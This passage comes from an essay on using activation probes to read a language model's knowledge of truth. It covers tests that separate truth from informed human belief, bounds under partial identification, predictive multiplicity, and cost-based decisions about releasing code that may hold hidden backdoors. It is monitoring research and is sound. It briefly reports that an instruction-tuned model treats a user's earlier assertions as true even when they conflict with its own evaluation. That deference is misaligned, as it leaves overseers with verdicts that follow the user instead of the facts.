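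These results may overstate how well the probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose the layer and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Someone working on statements that nobody can check would have to make both choices without those answers.

Their political claims suggest an improvement to Burns's test. Researchers could measure a feature's confidence on two groups of statements. The first group would contain statements that people have no opinion about but the model may have information on. The second would contain statements that have no right answer or that nothing could predict, such as a prediction about tomorrow's coin toss. A truth feature should be confident only on the first group, so the commentator feature would fail the test by being confident on both.

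### How context changes a probe's verdict

A truth probe's output should change when the text before a statement gives relevant evidence, and otherwise stay the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A typical item asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight and offers the answer "June". Premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" come before the item. The researchers compared the effect of such premises with that of unrelated sentences and strings of random characters.

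Relevant premises had the right effect on average. One supervised probe on Llama 2 7B gave claims an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting premises. But unrelated premises changed this probe's output about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones did, and random characters changed it slightly more than relevant premises did. For another probe of the same type, trained on examples that included premises, these ratios were between 0.5 and 0.6. So part of the apparent response to evidence may only be a reaction to added text of any kind.

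In later layers, an instruction-tuned model was also more likely than the same model without instruction tuning to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation. A probe might therefore classify the same program differently depending on what the user had said about it.

The researchers also shifted the model's activations for a premise towards "false" along the probe's direction and measured the effect on a later claim. Claims that followed from the premise became less probable, by up to around ten percentage points, and claims that it contradicted became more probable. The model therefore uses this direction, or something closely tied to it, when it draws inferences. But a person who stops believing a premise also stops believing what follows from it, so a direction that represents what humans believe could have the same effect.

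The added text can separate truth from belief only if it changes what people would believe without being evidence about the facts. The professor's opinion comes close, but it is some evidence about the answer when the model can't solve the problem itself. A better test might show a model a program with an obvious backdoor in one file, along with a randomly assigned note stating either that the program's reviewers had read that file or that they had skipped it. Reviewers who skipped the file would think the program had no backdoor, but the program would be the same in both cases. A probe whose output changed with the note would be tracking the reviewers' beliefs.

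*Truth-value judgment in language models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues that suggests such a test is feasible. In short stories where a character's belief could differ from the facts, linear probes could accurately read both the character's view and that of an all-knowing observer. However, a feature for what well-informed people generally believe might not depend on the reviewers in the prompt either, in which case it would pass the test along with the truth feature.

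### Which properties separate truth from informed belief

| Property | Truth feature | Human-belief feature | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1 | Yes | Yes | Excludes incoherent candidates |
| Several unsupervised methods find it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Measures prominence |
| It is undecided on claims with no right answer | Yes | Mostly | Excludes overconfident candidates |
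| Irrelevant text doesn't change its verdicts | Yes | Yes | Excludes accidents of the prompt |
| It is confident where people have no opinion | Yes, if the model has the information | Perhaps not | Can separate the two |
| Its verdicts stay the same when only people's beliefs change | Yes | Not if it follows the people in the prompt | Can separate the two |

The entries are ideals, and a real truth feature may fall short of some of them because the model has failed to work something out. Requiring a perfect score on the first four could therefore exclude the truth feature along with worse candidates.

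Checking consistency over long chains of inference might also distinguish a truth feature from one that tracks human beliefs. People's beliefs are consistent over short steps but not over long ones. A reviewer may accept a correct description of each line of a program and still believe that the program is safe, although the lines together imply a backdoor. A truth feature should mark both the descriptions and the backdoor's existence as true, so a long enough chain could reveal the difference without a label for the conclusion.

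To run this check, however, someone has to know that the lines imply a backdoor. A person or program that has established this has already answered the hard question. The statement is then checkable, and an ordinary label would separate the two features just as well.

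## Working with several candidates when none can be singled out

If no test can distinguish the remaining probes, a user can keep them all and check which conclusions hold no matter which one is right. Econometricians have long handled missing data this way.

### Reporting the range the data allow

Suppose 900 of 1,000 people answer a yes-no question and 450 of them say yes. The other 100 might all have said yes or all have said no, so the share of yes among the whole 1,000 is between 45% and 55%. In general, if a share r of people answer and a share q of those say yes:

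q · r ≤ share of yes ≤ q · r + (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of missing answers, so asking more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share of them answer. The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that bounds of this type are sharp, so narrowing the range requires extra information or assumptions.

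The usual extra assumption is that the missing people resemble those who answered, which gives a single figure of 50% here. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that this assumption may greatly reduce credibility, and describes research on the many weaker assumptions that narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. Identification is therefore a matter of degree, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasises.

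The same arithmetic applies to a probe's accuracy. If 70% of the statements it will judge are checkable and it judges 98% of those correctly, its overall accuracy is between 68.6% and 98.6%. A truth probe and a human-belief probe that tie on checkable statements have the same range. Parikh describes such a range as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero, because every value in it fits the observable data equally well.

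Wide ranges are often not much use. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative. Reporting only a range can also leave out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can give the same bounds on a treatment's average effect when only one contains good evidence that the treatment helps a particular group. For the same reason, a probe's user should report the 98% alongside the range.

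### Ambiguity and discrepancy

How much depends on the choice between tied models? Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, propose two measures. They start from a baseline model and consider every model whose error rate is at most ε higher:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one of these models disagrees with the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single one of them disagrees with it.

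In Marx and colleagues' smallest example, four linear classifiers are equally accurate on 100 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but every point gets conflicting predictions from some pair, so ambiguity is 100%. On real records used to predict rearrest, with ε at 1%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Adding a second criterion, similar accuracy across ethnic groups, still left 102 models within 1% of the best.

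They also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. If a probe has 1% error and a rival has at most 2%, the two can therefore disagree on at most 3% of the labelled statements. This bound doesn't limit how much they disagree about hard statements, where the measures would be useful.

To compute ambiguity exactly, Marx and colleagues take each person in turn and find the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. If its error is still within the tolerance, the prediction counts as ambiguous. Someone could do the same for each hard statement, but with 8,192 weights and 1,600 labels, a linear probe can almost always fit every label and give either verdict on one further statement, so ambiguity would be close to 100%. The measure becomes informative only with many more labels or a limit on the weights, and if the weights are limited, the result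 depends on the limit. Similarly, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that its results varied considerably depending on whether near-optimal loss, AUROC or calibration defined the set of competing models.

Training a batch of models and counting their disagreements takes less computation. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 classifiers with different penalties to the rearrest data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the true figures. Retraining can reveal disagreement, but because it samples only part of the Rashomon set, agreement within the batch does not rule out an accurate model that disagrees.

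### Searching for candidates that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train models to disagree instead of hoping that they will. Their running example is a classifier for photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It could learn the animal or the background. The method finds both possibilities in its first four steps and chooses between them in the fifth:

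1. Collect labelled training photographs and unlabelled target photographs, including some on which the two rules would differ, such as cows in a desert.
2. Train one network with several output heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly.
3. Penalise the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the target photographs. This is a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other.
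4. If necessary, also penalise a head whose mix of predictions strays from an expected mix. Otherwise a head could differ from the others by calling every target photograph a cow.
5. Label the few target photographs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

Simply rewarding disagreement in step 3 would not work, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its predictions on every target photograph. The mutual information between two such heads is as high as if they always agreed.

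Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training set, waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. With 16 target labels, the method's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4%. Applying step 5 to two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, because neither had learned a good rule that could be selected using the labels. In a simpler test, independently trained models each used a roughly equal mix of the available features. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, however, the method reached 55.0%, against 81.1% for an older method, when both used detailed group labels for tuning.

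Someone could run the first four steps on truth probes, with checkable statements as training data and hard statements as targets. But truth and informed belief are far from independent. If half the hard statements are true, informed people believe half of the hard statements, and the two properties agree on 90% of them, their mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1. A strong penalty would push the heads away from this pair, towards features less closely related to truth. A weaker penalty would help, as would target statements on which people do little better than chance.

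The last step is a greater obstacle because it requires labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree. Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose without target labels. A visualisation tool shows which part of an image each head relies on, and a person who knows which part matters picks the head. If one head tracks truth and another tracks human belief, the tool might highlight the same lines of a program for both, because reviewers and the model both judge the program by its code.

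Averaging the candidates removes the need to choose one, but the average can still be wrong. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares it to averaging contradictory causal models that fit the same data, which rarely gives the right answer. When models varied greatly on a stress test, their average could do worse than the best of them. The ensembles that Canavan and colleagues tried on truth-like features were also unreliable. If one probe gives the backdoor a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of 0.5 hides a disagreement worth knowing about.

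### Three candidates and 1,000 claims

Suppose three tied probes, f₁, f₂ and f₃, judge 1,000 claims. Each claim is that some piece of code is safe, and ordinary review can't settle any of them. The numbers are invented.

| f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 600 |
| false | false | false | 220 |
| true | true | false | 40 |
| true | false | true | 30 |
| true | false | false | 50 |
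| false | true | true | 20 |
| false | true | false | 10 |
| false | false | true | 30 |

The probes agree on 820 claims and disagree on 180. With f₁ as the baseline and only these three candidates, ambiguity is 18%. Discrepancy is 14%, because f₁ differs from f₂ on 110 claims and from f₃ on 140.

How much of the code is safe? The answer depends on what the user is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Share of code that is safe |
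|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| At most 5% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong | 55.9% to 82.1% |
| All the unanimous verdicts are right | 60% to 78% |
| One candidate is right about every claim | 67%, 68% or 72% |
| The unanimous verdicts are right, and disputed claims are true equally often | 73.2% |

The third row is Manski's calculation with the 180 disputed claims treated as missing answers, which puts the number of true claims between 600 and 780. In the second row, up to 41 of the 820 unanimous verdicts may be wrong in either direction, which widens the range by 4.1 percentage points at each end. The last row gives a single figure that matches none of the three candidates, so anyone who uses it can't also assume that one of them is right about every claim.

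Some decisions don't require a narrower range. If a company will adopt the code library as long as at least half of it is safe, the second row is enough to decide. But if the threshold is 70%, even the fourth row isn't enough.

For individual claims, the user can provisionally release the 600 pieces that all three probes accept and hold back the 220 that they all reject. Of the 180 disputed pieces, those that a deeper search could settle should go to specialists, and the rest should stay open. Settling all 180 by majority vote would be a poor substitute, because if f₁ tracks truth and the other two track slightly different versions of informed belief, the majority is wrong on the 70 claims where f₁ disagrees with both of them.

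Unanimity would be strong evidence if the probes made independent errors. If three such probes were each wrong on 6.4% of claims, we would expect them to agree on about 82% of claims and all be wrong on fewer than one in 1,000. But these probes use the same model's activations and were trained on the same labels. If the model represents a component's workings incorrectly, or if all three probes track versions of informed belief, they will make many of the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes would not show up in the table, which would look the same even if 100 of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

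### Is truth on the list?

When the probes disagree about a claim, at least one must be right, but all three may still fail to track truth in general. As with Duhem's two theories of light, the right candidate may be one that nobody has listed. John Stuart Mill had made the point more broadly, writing that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes explain all the known facts and that there are probably a thousand more our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

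Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford argues that this pattern is typical, so our best current theories probably have *unconceived alternatives* too. He concedes that the historical evidence is fallible, and several philosophers have criticised the inference.

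Research on truth probes has a short record of the same kind. Researchers fitted probes to labels and later found that other properties matched the labels too, such as whether a statement would be true without its "not", how likely the text was, or the model's judgement of its own answer. This is some reason to expect the current list of rivals is incomplete.

Burns expected so few candidates that one to three bits would be enough to choose among them. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tests part of this expectation by running contrast-consistent search repeatedly, each time requiring a direction perpendicular to all earlier ones. The first 20 directions had similar accuracy. For a model trained to answer questions, removing the first direction lowered the next probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Since combinations of these directions often work well too, the essay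 estimates that choosing one takes at least 20 bits.

Burns replied that only functionally different candidates matter. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many directions will separate them and give the same verdicts. Lee and colleagues similarly treat two predictors as equivalent if they agree on every item in the target set. The relevant number is therefore how many different sets of verdicts the 20 probes give on hard statements, which can't be inferred from their accuracy on labelled questions.

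The list could still be very long. Suppose a model stores facts in separate groups, each along its own direction, and 30 of these groups contain nothing that people can check. Reversing a probe's classifications in any of those groups would not change its score on the labelled statements, and the probe would still classify a statement and its negation oppositely. That allows 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, and choosing one takes 30 bits of information. A penalty on large weights would avoid these arbitrary reversals by giving the unlabelled groups no weight, but then the probe couldn't classify the statements in them.

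A researcher can search for rival probes more systematically than for the rival theories in Stanford's problem. Nobody can list every possible physical theory, but 8,192 weights and a constant completely specify a linear probe on a given layer. Varying the random seed is a poor way to search. Parikh notes that models trained from different seeds often reason in similar ways, and describes how Feng and colleagues trained image classifiers to be accurate but different from one another. One recognised a tiger by its stripes and another by the surrounding jungle. Even a thorough search of linear probes would miss a truth feature that was on another layer or was not represented as a direction. The model might also have no truth feature, and a researcher might find the right direction without realising that it tracks truth.

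It therefore makes sense to include "none of these" as a candidate. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the three probes tracks truth and divides that equally among them, so f₁ starts at about 27%. New evidence then rules out f₂ and f₃ but doesn't affect the odds between f₁ and "none of these". The probability that f₁ tracks truth rises to about 57%. Without the extra candidate, the same evidence would have made f₁ look certain.

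### Deciding without believing

Van Fraassen advises believing exactly as much as we need to take full advantage of a theory. Many philosophers reply that we should believe as much as the evidence allows. For someone using a probe, the more practical difficulty is that different uses need different beliefs. An archivist who only records the three verdicts doesn't need to believe any of them. An engineer has to release the code or hold it back, but can do either without deciding which probe tracks truth.

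Suppose that releasing an unsafe piece costs $1 million and holding back a safe one costs $50,000. If w is the probability that the piece is unsafe, holding it back has the lower expected cost when:

w × $1,000,000 > (1 − w) × $50,000

This is the case whenever w is above about 4.8%. If one probe rejects a piece and the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the probe is right, the engineer should hold the piece back, even though it is probably safe. The engineer follows the cautious probe here because of the consequences of error. That is no evidence that the probe tracks truth, so its outputs deserve no extra trust in other decisions.

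An automatic system needs a rule for every case. It could hold back every piece that at least one of the three probes rejects, which is 400 pieces instead of the 280 that f₁ alone rejects. This stricter rule is better if at least six of the 120 additional pieces are unsafe. By the same threshold, releasing the 600 pieces that all three probes accept is justified only if fewer than 4.8% of them are unsafe. If a deep search of 65 of these pieces, chosen at random, found no faults, that would support a rate below 4.8% at 95% confidence, but only for faults that such a search can detect.

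Abstaining is reasonable when waiting does little harm, the default is safe, and someone can use the time to learn more. With w at 30%, holding the piece back is the cheaper immediate choice, with an expected cost of $35,000. A $20,000 search that reliably settles the question is therefore worth paying for. If the search costs $60,000, or would not settle the question, the engineer should hold the piece back and record the claim as undecided.

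For the drug in the first table, abstaining is much harder to justify, because withholding a good drug can harm patients as much as prescribing a bad one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, so the decision depends on which probe is more likely to be right.
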